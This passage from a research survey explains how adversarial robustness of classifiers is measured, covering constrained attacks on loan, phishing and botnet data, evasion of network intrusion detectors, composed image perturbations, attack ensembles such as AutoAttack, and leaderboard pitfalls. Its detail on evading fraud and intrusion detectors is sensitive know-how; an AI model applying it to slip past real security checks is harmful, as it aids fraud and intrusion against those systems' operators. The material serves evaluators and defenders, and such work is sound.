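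Other studies suggest that the importance of individual features is a poor guide to which combinations of changes will work. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) found that a successful attack can include many single-feature changes that push the model's prediction the wrong way for the attacker. *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection* (2014) found that attacks changed only two of nine top-ranked features. The ranking used information gain, a standard measure of how well one feature separates the classes.

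Searching only a few promising features can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) speeds up attacks by first searching only the features that earlier attacks changed most often. With a very small set of features, this search often finds no attack when a search of all the features would find one. The method therefore tries larger sets, up to 40% of the features, beyond which a full search is more efficient.

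### Which combinations are possible in real data?

An attacker can't combine changes freely in a real table. Some features, such as a person's age, are immutable. Values also have to be valid, so a loan can't have a negative amount, or two purposes when the form allows one. And features depend on each other. For example, the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, found 13 studies that handled all three kinds of constraint.

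Dependencies between features can make a single-feature attack impossible. Itzhakev and colleagues give the example of body mass index, which depends on height and weight. If an attacker changes the weight in a medical record, the body mass index has to change too. The smallest valid attack on weight therefore changes two features, and an L0 limit of 1 would exclude it.

Applying these constraints during the attack rather than after it can change the result greatly. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested fraud and credit risk models with the same gradient attack and the same limit on the size of the change. On loan records from Lending Club, they first ran the attack without constraints and then discarded the invalid records, which left an average of 3.7 successful attacks. When they built the constraints into the attack and let it change only features that a borrower could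 control, the average was 2,832.3.

The filtered attack almost always failed because it was not designed to produce valid records. A defender who saw only 3.7 successes might think the constraints made the model safe, when an attacker who took them into account could succeed hundreds of times as often.

Zeng and colleagues also show that an attacker may be unable to produce a record even if it is valid. For example, a loan application with a better credit-bureau history may be valid, but the applicant can't edit the bureau's files. On a dataset of online payments, building validity into the attack increased the number of successes, and then restricting the attack to features the attacker controls reduced that number.

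When evaluators don't have a list of the constraints, they can use an attack called CaFA, which infers relations between features from the data. As *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes it, CaFA first alters a record, then uses a logic solver to check it against these relations, and adjusts some features if the altered record breaks any. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* left CaFA out because CaFA's tool for finding relations couldn't handle the number of constraints in that study's data.

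### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, developed CAA, an attack for tables with known constraints. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for the robustness of neural networks on tabular data, adopted CAA as its standard attack.

CAA begins with a gradient attack that raises the model's loss while penalising broken constraints. It maximises

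$$\ell(h(x), y) - \sum_j \text{penalty}_j(x),$$

where $h$ is the model and each penalty is zero if the record satisfies constraint $j$. For the rule about loan accounts, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\; \text{open accounts} - \text{total accounts}).$$

A record with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total gets a penalty of 2. The attack does not change immutable features, and after each step it recalculates any feature determined by a formula.

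When the gradient attack fails on a record, CAA runs a slower one called MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered records and creates new ones from the most promising. It favours records that fool the model, stay close to the original and break few constraints. It needs the model's scores but not its gradients.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, tested an improved version on five types of neural network and four datasets, with an L2 limit of 0.5. They attacked only records in the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing links, rejected loans and botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers). Some of the robust accuracies were:

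| Data and model | No attack | Gradient attack | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Botnet traffic, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

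On the botnet data, which has 756 features and 360 constraints, the gradient attack failed on all five models. But MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero, so the gradient attack's failure is weak evidence that no successful changes exist.

A longer search also mattered more than larger changes. On the botnet data, raising the L2 limit had little effect. But in the 2023 experiments, increasing MOEVA's budget from 10,000 to 40,000 queries cut RLN's robust accuracy from 94% to 1%. TabTransformer's stayed at 95.3%, which could mean that no valid combination of changes defeats it, or that MOEVA didn't find one.

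#### Ten threat models

The 2023 benchmark tests attackers with five levels of access:

| Scenario | Access to the model | Data available to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A | full parameters | full training set |
| B | queries | full training set |
| C | none | full training set |
| D | none | 10% of the training set |
| E | none | different data from the same distribution |

Each scenario has two versions, one in which the attacker knows the constraints and one in which the attacker doesn't, giving ten threat models. In scenarios C to E, the attacker uses a surrogate model and relies on transfer.

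Attackers who knew the constraints often didn't need the training data. On the loan and phishing datasets, models with ordinary training were vulnerable even in scenario E. On the botnet data, transfer attacks failed even when the attacker had the full training set.

Attackers who didn't know the constraints failed completely in the transfer scenarios. This result depends on how attacks are scored. Simonetto and colleagues count every invalid record as a failed attack because they assume the system checks every constraint and quarantines any record that breaks one. A bank that doesn't run these checks shouldn't expect the same protection. The constraints may also be hard to keep secret, since anyone who understands loans knows that open accounts can't outnumber total accounts.

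Adversarial training helped some of the models, even though the training examples were generated without regard to the constraints. In the 2024 experiments, it raised RLN's robust accuracy on the loan data from 0% to 63%. But on the same data, it reduced TabNet's accuracy on the attacked class to 0%, even without an attack.

### Forty-two features of network traffic

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested network intrusion detectors with an attack that changes one feature at a time and accumulates the changes. Each record summarises a network connection, called a flow, with 82 features. The attacker controls what their own computer sends and when, but not how the victim's computer replies, so Zaro let the attacker modify only 42 features, including the connection's duration and the size and timing of the attacker's packets.

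The study converts features to a logarithmic scale and standardises them, then allows the attacker to change each one by at most $\epsilon$ (an L∞ limit). At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the attacker can roughly double a typical feature, and at $\epsilon = 0.5$ can multiply it by about five. Zaro considers the smaller limit plausible for a real attacker and the larger one a stress test.

The main query attack, SimBA, is a coordinate search. It goes through the 42 features in random order, tries moving each one up or down by $\epsilon$, and keeps the change if the detector's attack score falls. After two passes, the altered flow may differ from the original in all 42 features. The search tries at most 168 changes, whereas there are $3^{42}$, or about $10^{20}$, combinations of moving each feature up, moving it down or leaving it alone.

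Zaro tested two detectors made of decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks (a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer). Each was set to raise false alarms on about 1% of harmless flows. The share of attacks that they detected was:

| Detector | Random changes, ε = 0.5 | Coordinate search, ε = 0.2 | Coordinate search, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
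| XGBoost | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| 1D-CNN | 96.7% | 90.9% | 18.7% |
| FT-Transformer | 98.8% | 94.6% | 66.7% |

Moving features in random directions, by the same amount as the search did, had little effect. Changing many features therefore isn't enough if the attacker doesn't know which way to move them.

Like the greedy attack on the scam detector, a coordinate search can miss a pair of changes that work only together. SimBA tries only the largest permitted step in each direction, so it could also jump over the points where a decision tree's output changes. Zaro therefore ran a second search that tried values on either side of these points, but detection stayed above 99% for both tree-based detectors.

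To check for missed combinations, Zaro translated the tree-based detectors into a mixed-integer program, a system of equations and inequalities that a solver can search for every permitted combination of changes. If the solver proves that no solution exists for a flow, no attack within the limits can succeed on it. For at least 99.8% of flows at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and 98.8% at $\epsilon = 0.5$, no permitted combination could evade either detector.

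In some settings, the exact search found fewer successful attacks than the coordinate search, by a few tenths of a percentage point. This should be impossible on the same flows under the same rules, so the flows or the rules presumably differed slightly. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion that the coordinate search missed few joint attacks on the tree-based detectors.

Zaro suggests, but has not tested, that these detectors rely heavily on features the attacker can't change. The six-feature detector would behave the same way if every malicious item had 10 points that the attacker couldn't remove, because even removing all six features would then fail to evade detection.

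The neural networks were not tested with an exact search, so a better attack could lower their detection rates further. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the coordinate search reduced the 1D-CNN's detection rate to 90.9%, while a gradient attack that uses the network's parameters and changes all the features together reduced it only to 97.0%. But the two attacks ran on different samples, and the coordinate search's sample seems to have had a larger share of the rare attack types that the neural networks handled worst.

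Many of the altered flows were impossible because the attacks changed related features separately. Bytes per second, for example, must equal total bytes divided by duration. On average, 74% to 93% of altered flows broke a given relation like this. Zaro repeated most of the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. The results barely changed, with the 1D-CNN detecting 20.7% of attacks at $\epsilon = 0.5$, compared with 18.7% before. As in the loan experiment by Zeng and colleagues, discarding the invalid records afterwards would have made the attack look much weaker than it was. Even the repaired records may not correspond to any real sequence of packets, so attacks on actual traffic would be a stronger test.

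Zaro's main finding concerns attacks the detectors had never seen, for which researchers sometimes substitute altered versions of known attacks. Zaro retrained each detector without one family of attacks, such as password guessing or port scanning, and then tested it on that family. Averaged over the families, the random forest caught 76.2% of these unseen attacks and XGBoost caught 40.2%. The neural networks did worse, at 25.8% for the 1D-CNN and 22.8% for the FT-Transformer. XGBoost had withstood combinations of changes to known attacks as well as the random forest had, yet it missed more than twice as many attacks from new families.

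## What happens when different kinds of perturbation are combined?

Most of the limits described so far cover one kind of change, such as shifting each pixel or feature by a small amount. An attacker can also rotate an image or alter its colours. Even a rotation of a few degrees moves the edges in the picture, so many pixel values can change by far more than an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows. A threat model that covers both noise and rotation has to combine two perturbation sets, and the measured robustness depends on how it combines them.

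### Union and composition

In a union, the attacker picks one kind of change for each input, such as noise or rotation. In a composition, the attacker applies several kinds to the same input, one after another. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are two kinds of change with adjustable strengths $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the attacker can submit

$$A_1(x;\delta_1) \text{ or } A_2(x;\delta_2) \;\;(\text{union}), \qquad A_2\big(A_1(x;\delta_1);\delta_2\big) \;\;(\text{composition}).$$

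An attacker who may compose changes can also leave one of them out, so the composition includes every attack in the union.

As with single features, a system can withstand each kind of change alone and still fail when the attacker combines them. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, let the attacker brighten an image by adding up to 0.2 to every pixel value, and raise its contrast by multiplying every value by up to 1.3. Values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose that a toy classifier looks at a single pixel, whose value is 0.5, and answers correctly as long as the value stays below 0.9:

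| Change | Pixel value | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness only | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.70 | right |
| Contrast only | 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 | right |
| Contrast, then brightness | 0.65 + 0.2 = 0.85 | right |
| Brightness, then contrast | 0.70 × 1.3 = 0.91 | wrong |

The classifier withstands every attack in the union, but brightening the image and then raising the contrast defeats it. Raising the contrast first and then brightening the image does not, because the contrast change no longer multiplies the added brightness.

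Part of the attacker's advantage here comes from having two full budgets instead of one. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) considers an attacker who must split a single budget between the two perturbations, so that using half of one limit leaves only half of the other. In the toy example, this attacker can raise the pixel to about 0.70, no higher than with brightness alone.

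For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, the paper proves that a model robust to each of several norm-limited changes is also robust to mixtures of them that share a budget. If one change can take at most 6 points off the score and another at most 4, half of each takes off at most 3 + 2 = 5, which is less than the first change could take off alone. Neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved the same way. But the result does not extend to mixtures of L∞ noise and spatial changes such as rotation, which can be stronger than either attack alone even on a linear model. This is because half a rotation may do more than half the damage of a full one.

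### Stacking changes on one image

Hsiung and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with up to six kinds of change: hue, saturation, rotation by up to 10 degrees, brightness, contrast and L∞ noise. Their attack uses gradients to set the strength of each change in turn, and also searches for the most damaging order. It left the following accuracies:

| Changes the attacker may combine | Ordinary model | Model trained against noise | Model trained against compositions |
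|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
| All except noise | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| All six | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

The model trained against noise did worse than the ordinary model until the attacker could add noise. Its lower accuracy on unaltered images explains only part of this. When the attacker could use every change except noise, the noise-trained model kept 14% of its original accuracy, while the ordinary model kept 28%.

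The order of the perturbations also mattered. Against the model trained on noise, changing the contrast and then adding noise succeeded on 58.2% of the images the model had originally classified correctly, compared with 48.8% in the reverse order. Adding noise last also worked better when the other change was to hue, saturation, rotation or brightness. This is probably because the attack can tailor noise to the final image only if it adds the noise last, while a later change distorts the noise.

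The order effect may therefore come partly from the search method. When Hsiung and colleagues adjusted all the strengths at once, the attack generally got weaker. Against a noise-trained CIFAR-10 model, the success rate with all six changes fell from about 96% to 72%. A joint search should in principle do at least as well, but it has to handle more variables at once. Applying the changes in a random order also overstates robustness. The same model kept 10.8% accuracy with random orders and 3.7% with orders chosen by the attack.

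### Attacking one channel or both

Each row of the ImageNet table adds a new kind of change, so the table can't separate the effect of combining changes from the effect of the new change itself. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison by running the same attack on each of a model's two inputs separately and on both together.

The model predicts whether the price of gold in Shanghai will rise or fall the next day. It receives two images made from the same 15 trading days, a price chart and a grid of technical indicators. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 1/255. Ma scores the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing and −1 when every prediction is wrong. For a small neural network, the scores were:

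| How the model uses the images | No attack | Attack on chart | Attack on indicators | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks them into one input | 0.089 | −0.104 | −0.094 | −0.317 |
| Processes them separately, then merges the results | 0.121 | −0.029 | 0.084 | −0.072 |

The joint attack does roughly as much damage as the two separate attacks added together. In the stacked model, the separate attacks lowered the score by 0.193 and 0.183, or 0.376 in total, compared with 0.406 for the joint attack. When Ma repeated the test using only days with larger price moves, the joint attack did slightly less damage than the sum of the separate ones. So there is no consistent sign that the two attacks reinforce each other, but a defender who tested only one channel would still have underestimated the danger. This is clearest for the model that processes the images separately, whose score barely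 drops when the attacker changes only the indicators.

The evidence is limited because the model was hardly better than guessing before the attacks, and the main test covered only 279 days. For a larger network, attacking the indicators alone made every prediction wrong, so attacking the chart too could not add errors.

### Searching for bad combinations

Robustness tests often apply one change at a time. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted photographs, has 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, but each image has only one. Testing combinations takes a lot of computation because their number grows quickly with the number of kinds of change. With four kinds at six levels each (counting "off" as a level), there are $6^4 = 1{,}296$ settings, and each requires a run through the whole test set.

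*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches this space with a limited number of tests. It looks for settings that do a lot of damage while keeping the inputs close to the originals, since a model's failure on an unrecognisable image reveals little. The target is the Pareto front. A setting is on the front if no other setting is at least as good on both counts and better on one. TESTNAV is a genetic algorithm, like MOEVA, and keeps the best trade-offs it has found.

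Arif and colleagues tested an image classifier, a model that detects paraphrased questions, and a code-writing model on two sets of programming problems. The changes included blur and noise for images, typos and synonyms for questions, and altered spacing and letter case for code. They compared TESTNAV with random search, a greedy search and an ordinary genetic algorithm. TESTNAV found the complete Pareto front up to 2.15 times faster than other methods that found all of it.

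That is the best case, and TESTNAV was not always the fastest. Arif and colleagues scored how early each method found the front on four test sets, using two measures of resemblance for each. TESTNAV came first in three of the eight comparisons, including both for images. Greedy search also came first in three, and the ordinary genetic algorithm in two.

The paper does not report how many more failures TESTNAV found, but it does test all 1,296 settings to establish the true fronts. Across the eight comparisons, 140 of the 170 settings on those fronts combined at least two kinds of change, so testing one kind at a time would have missed them. For images, with one measure of resemblance, the count was 18 of 27.

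Single changes are still worth testing first. In that image comparison, 9 of the 20 single-change settings were on the front, compared with 18 of 1,275 combinations. TESTNAV applies the same setting to every input, so it doesn't find the worst combination for each one.

Combinations can also cause failures that no single change causes alone. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests robot-control models under unusual but non-adversarial conditions. One model, π0.5, completed 70.0% of attempts under a change to the task conditions and 92.5% when an object had a different colour. With both changes, it completed 12.5%. If the combination had caused only the failures that each change causes alone, the model would have completed at least 100 − 30 − 7.5 = 62.5% of attempts.

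That result may reflect the test more than the robot. The five models in this comparison are quite different, yet all scored between 9% and 13% on the combination. There are only eight test tasks, so these scores could mean that the combination made seven of them nearly impossible for any model. The benchmark's human reviewers checked 1,648 altered tasks, but these appear to cover only single changes. π0.5 scored 73.8% under another combination but 19.8% under one of its component changes alone, which suggests that the two tests applied that change differently. Other combinations did little harm, and all five models still completed at least 75% of attempts under one that combined three changes.

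### Robustness to many kinds of attack

Early work on several kinds of attack concentrated on unions, where the attacker may use any one of the kinds. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against L1, L2 and L∞ changes by trying all three at each step of the attack and keeping the one that raised the loss most. Accuracy against the union reached 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

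Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against a wider range of attacks. The nine types were the three norm-limited ones, colour shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic distortions, two attacks based on JPEG compression, and changes limited by a measure of perceived difference. They used 20 strengths of each type and applied the resulting 180 attacks one at a time. They also criticise the kind of composition that Hsiung and colleagues use, because shifting the hue of a whole image is a weaker attack than choosing a colour change for each pixel.

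Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each model with a specialist, a small network trained against that particular attack:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{model's accuracy under the attack}}{\text{specialist's accuracy under the attack}}.$$

The best average score across the attacks was 67.76. The best worst-case score, which counts only the attack that hurt the model most, was 3.30. If the specialist gets 60% of images right under an attack, a model with a score of 3.30 gets only about 2% right, which is worse than guessing among ten classes.

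The model with the highest average score wasn't among the top three in the worst case, so its worst-case score was at most 2.47, more than 65 points below its average. In one experiment, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score and made the model more vulnerable to elastic distortions.

The worst-case score depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes, because adding an attack can lower it but never raise it. It can also overstate accuracy against an attacker who chooses the most effective attack for each image. If one attack fools the classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under either attack but 0% against an attacker who can choose between them for each image.

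Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned a noise-trained model against 21 types of attack, including fog, snow and blur. Each training step uses one type, and the method favours types that have recently improved overall robustness. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under attack rose from 33.5% to 51.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly.

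Five other ways of scheduling the same training reached between 51.2% and 52.1%, so most of this gain came from training on all 21 types. Wang and colleagues report averages over attacks applied one at a time, so their results don't show whether the worst-case gap has narrowed or whether the model withstands combined attacks.

### When the defender doesn't know the perturbation set

Training against 21 attacks requires the defender to know what they are. Dai and Mittal (2022), in *Learner Knowledge Levels in Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguish defenders by how well they can describe the attacker's changes. A defender with full knowledge can define the perturbation set mathematically, or at least generate examples from it for training. A defender with partial knowledge can only approximate the set. For example, a defender may want to resist every change that people wouldn't notice,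 but nobody has an exact formula for what people notice.

Dai and colleagues add the case of no knowledge, in which the defender prepares for entirely the wrong attacks. For example, a defender may train against invisible noise and then face an attacker who puts a visible patch on the image. The defender's knowledge is separate from the attacker's, so even an attacker who knows nothing about the model may happen to use a kind of change that the defender never considered.

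Dai and Mittal describe two ways to deal with partial knowledge. One is to train on a better approximation. Perceptual adversarial training, for example, limits changes using a neural network-based distance that tracks human perception more closely than a norm does. This improved robustness to norm-limited, spatial and colour attacks. The other is to train the model so that its loss rises only gradually as attacks move beyond those used in training, though this significantly reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

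MultiRobustBench tests how well training against some attacks protects a model against others, because none of its 16 models had trained on all 180 attacks. Dai and colleagues found that robustness often carries over on average. The model with the second-best average score, 65.44, had trained only against L2 changes, which made up less than 3% of the attacks. But for every model, at least one attack reduced accuracy to almost nothing. The two best worst-case scores were only 3.30 and 3.04, both from models that had used perceptual training.

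Training against one kind of change can also make a model more vulnerable to another. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model against one attack type after another and measured its accuracy under the others each time. Training against norm-limited noise improved accuracy under most other types, but training against most of those types reduced accuracy under noise. The noise-trained ImageNet model did poorly on hue and rotation, so noise training doesn't help against everything.

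Dai and Mittal suggest that defenders who discover a new kind of attack should adapt an existing model to it instead of retraining from scratch, but in 2022 they knew of no work that did this with only a few examples of the attack. Fine-tuning on small images has since become fast. Wang and colleagues' method covers all 21 attack types in about 40 minutes, though it still needs a program that can generate each attack.

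## How is worst-case robustness measured?

Once the evaluator has fixed the perturbation set, a system is robust on an input if no permitted change makes the system fail. Checking this exactly is usually impractical. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that the problem is NP-hard in most practical settings, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Evaluators therefore try to bound worst-case robustness from above and below.

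### Lower and upper bounds

A successful attack proves that a failure exists, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on the altered input. Because a better attack might succeed where earlier ones failed, the best attacks found so far give only a lower bound on how vulnerable the system is.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the allowed set changes the system's answer. An input without a certificate may still be safe, so certificates give an upper bound on vulnerability.

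Here are some invented results for 1,000 images:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 60 |
| Right at first, but an attack succeeds | 320 |
| Right, with a certificate | 450 |
| Right, with no successful attack and no certificate | 170 |

The worst-case error rate is between 38% and 55%, so the true robust accuracy is between 45% and 62%. An evaluator who ran only attacks would report 62%, the highest figure consistent with the evidence. A stronger attack might show that some of the 170 undecided images are vulnerable, and a better proof method might show that others are safe.

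### Projected gradient descent

Most estimates of the lower bound start with projected gradient descent. With an L∞ limit of $\epsilon$ per pixel, the attack works like this:

1. Add a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each pixel.
2. Calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
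4. If a pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit. If its value is no longer valid, move it back into the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model gives a wrong answer or the steps run out.

As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the correction in step 4.

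*Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for automated robustness testing, defaults to 100 steps of 2/255 each, with a limit of 8/255. A pixel that kept changing in the same direction from its original value would reach the limit in four steps. The other steps are useful because the best direction for one pixel can change as the others change.

A random start helps when the gradient at the original image is flat or misleading. Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten starting points works well.

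The choice of loss also matters. The usual one, cross-entropy, depends on the probability that the model gives the correct class. An alternative, the difference of logits ratio, uses the raw scores $z$:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives scores of 8, 5 and 2, and the correct class has the 8. This loss is then −3/6, or −0.5. If the designer multiplies every score by ten, the classifier's answers stay the same and so does this loss. But the probability of the correct class rises from about 95% to almost exactly 100%, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that rounding errors can swamp it. An attack that uses cross-entropy might then fail even though the classifier is no more robust than before.

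### Attack ensembles

Because any single attack can fail for reasons like this, evaluators run several different ones and count an input as robust only if they all fail. AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically, one with each of the losses above. The third searches for the smallest change that moves the input across the boundary between two classes. The fourth is the Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so can still work when a defence obscures them.

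*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives an example with 50 images and an adversarially trained model. Ordinary projected gradient descent left 58% accuracy. Of the 46 images that the model had classified correctly before any attack, the cross-entropy version of AutoAttack's gradient attack fooled it on 19, and AutoAttack's other gradient attack fooled it on one of the remaining 27. That left 26 of the 50 images classified correctly, or 52% accuracy. The leaderboard lists the same model at 59.53%, so the small sample distorted the estimate more than the choice of attack did.

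RobustBench's table of downloadable models includes these results for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255:

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson 2024 (first) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse 2024 (second) | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Undefended model | 94.78% | 0.00% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks the Bartoldson model first, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust model, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The results may differ because RobustBench publishes the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for a model, and another attack may have reduced MeanSparse's score to 73.10%.

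Small differences between models on the leaderboard don't mean much. The top two are 0.6 points apart, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, which used a shortened AutoAttack on a quarter of the test images, reported scores about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's.

The leaderboard also doesn't show how much a defence reduces ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ limit, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images.

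RobustBench runs the same attack, AutoAttack, on every model, so it restricts which defences it accepts. It generally excludes defences that are randomised, have zero gradients, or run an optimisation loop for each input, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Evaluators who want to test such defences need an adaptive attack. If the system has a separate detector, the attack's objective needs to cover both the classifier and the detector.

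### Is there a best attack?

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, took eight well-known attacks apart and recombined their components in every possible way. The components were four losses, three ways of weighting the features, three norms, four optimisers, and two optional steps, one of which was the random start. This gives

$$4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 576$$

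attacks, 568 of them new. They tested all of these on seven datasets, which included images, network traffic, phishing pages and malware.

No attack was best at every perturbation size, and the rankings depended heavily on the target model. With an L2 limit on MNIST, the ten best attacks on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. An evaluator who chose an attack because it worked well on undefended models could easily overestimate how much a defence helps.

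The rankings carried over between similar datasets, such as two sets of network traffic, but the CIFAR-10 rankings didn't carry over to any other dataset. Rankings also changed with the norm. For example, a random start often helps, but it works badly with an L0 limit because changing every feature uses up most of the budget.

The attack's loss made little difference on ordinary CIFAR-10 models, where cross-entropy did better than the difference of logits ratio in about half of the comparisons. On adversarially trained models, cross-entropy did better in 96% of them. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that attacks using cross-entropy are well suited to these models because the models were trained with the same loss.

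On MNIST, the best new L∞ attack brought accuracy below 1% with changes only 8% smaller than the best known attack needed. The reduction was 50% for L2 attacks and 41% for L0. The improvement may have been smaller for L∞ because researchers have concentrated on those attacks.

### Detecting a weak attack

Evaluators can't be sure that they have found the best attack, but they can often tell when they haven't. The warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list include random noise finding failures that the gradient misses, and an attack with no size limit succeeding less than 100% of the time. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes on each input to see whether noise finds any such failures. They also recommend two other tests:

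- Double the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the attack had stopped too early. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gradient attacks with an L∞ limit of 8/255 generally stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps, but some cases have required a million.
- Attack a similar model without the defence. If the attack fails there too, the fault probably lies with the attack.

Some robustness claims can't be true of any defence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give that grey image a single answer, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. If an evaluation measures a higher figure, its attack is too weak.

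Evaluators should compare attacks input by input, because average success rates can hide a problem with an attack. Suppose a gradient attack succeeds on 60% of images and a query attack on 40%. The gradient attack is expected to do better because it uses more information. But the query attack may still succeed on many images where the gradient attack failed, which would show that the gradient attack has a problem.

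*Auto-ART* automates some of this screening, including a comparison of white-box and black-box attacks, but passing the tests doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy every item on their checklist.

### Curves over the perturbation budget

A robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 says little about what happens at 4/255 or 12/255. Evaluators can find out by plotting robust accuracy against the size of the permitted change. If $d(x)$ is the smallest change that fools the model on input $x$, then

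$$\rho(\epsilon) = \text{share of inputs with } d(x) > \epsilon.$$

Suppose a model gets one of five images wrong without an attack, and the smallest successful changes to the other four are 2, 5, 9 and 14 (in units of 1/255). Its robust accuracy is 60% at a limit of 4, 40% at a limit of 8 and 20% at a limit of 10. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change therefore gives the robust accuracy at every limit from one run per image. Ordinary projected gradient descent has to run again for each limit.

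Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plotted these curves in *Adversarial Frontiers* for 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. They found that ranking defences at a single limit can be misleading. At the standard L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a model trained against L∞ changes kept 70.3% accuracy, while one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ changes kept 58.9%. But the curves cross at a larger limit, beyond which the second model is more accurate.

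To compare whole curves, Scionis and colleagues measure the area under each one and divide it by the area for an imaginary defence that does as well on each image as the best real defence did. The second model scores slightly higher on this measure, with 60.4% to the first model's 59.5%. But if a real attacker can make only small changes, the left-hand side of the curve is what matters to the defender, and the first model leads there.

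As the L2 limit varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the rankings. As the L∞ limit varied on ImageNet, all ten defences moved at least two places. Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of L∞ curves cross beyond the standard limit, so most of the movement on ImageNet presumably happened at smaller limits, where accuracy on unaltered images affects the rankings more.

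They also used the curves to measure how much room for improvement AutoAttack leaves. They started with a pool of attacks and recorded the smallest change that any of them found for each image. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier. They then built ensembles that came as close to the frontier as possible with a limited number of queries, and tested these on 13 defences that they hadn't used to choose the attacks. At AutoAttack's standard limits, the results with 12,000 queries per image were:

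| Norm | Defences on which the new ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

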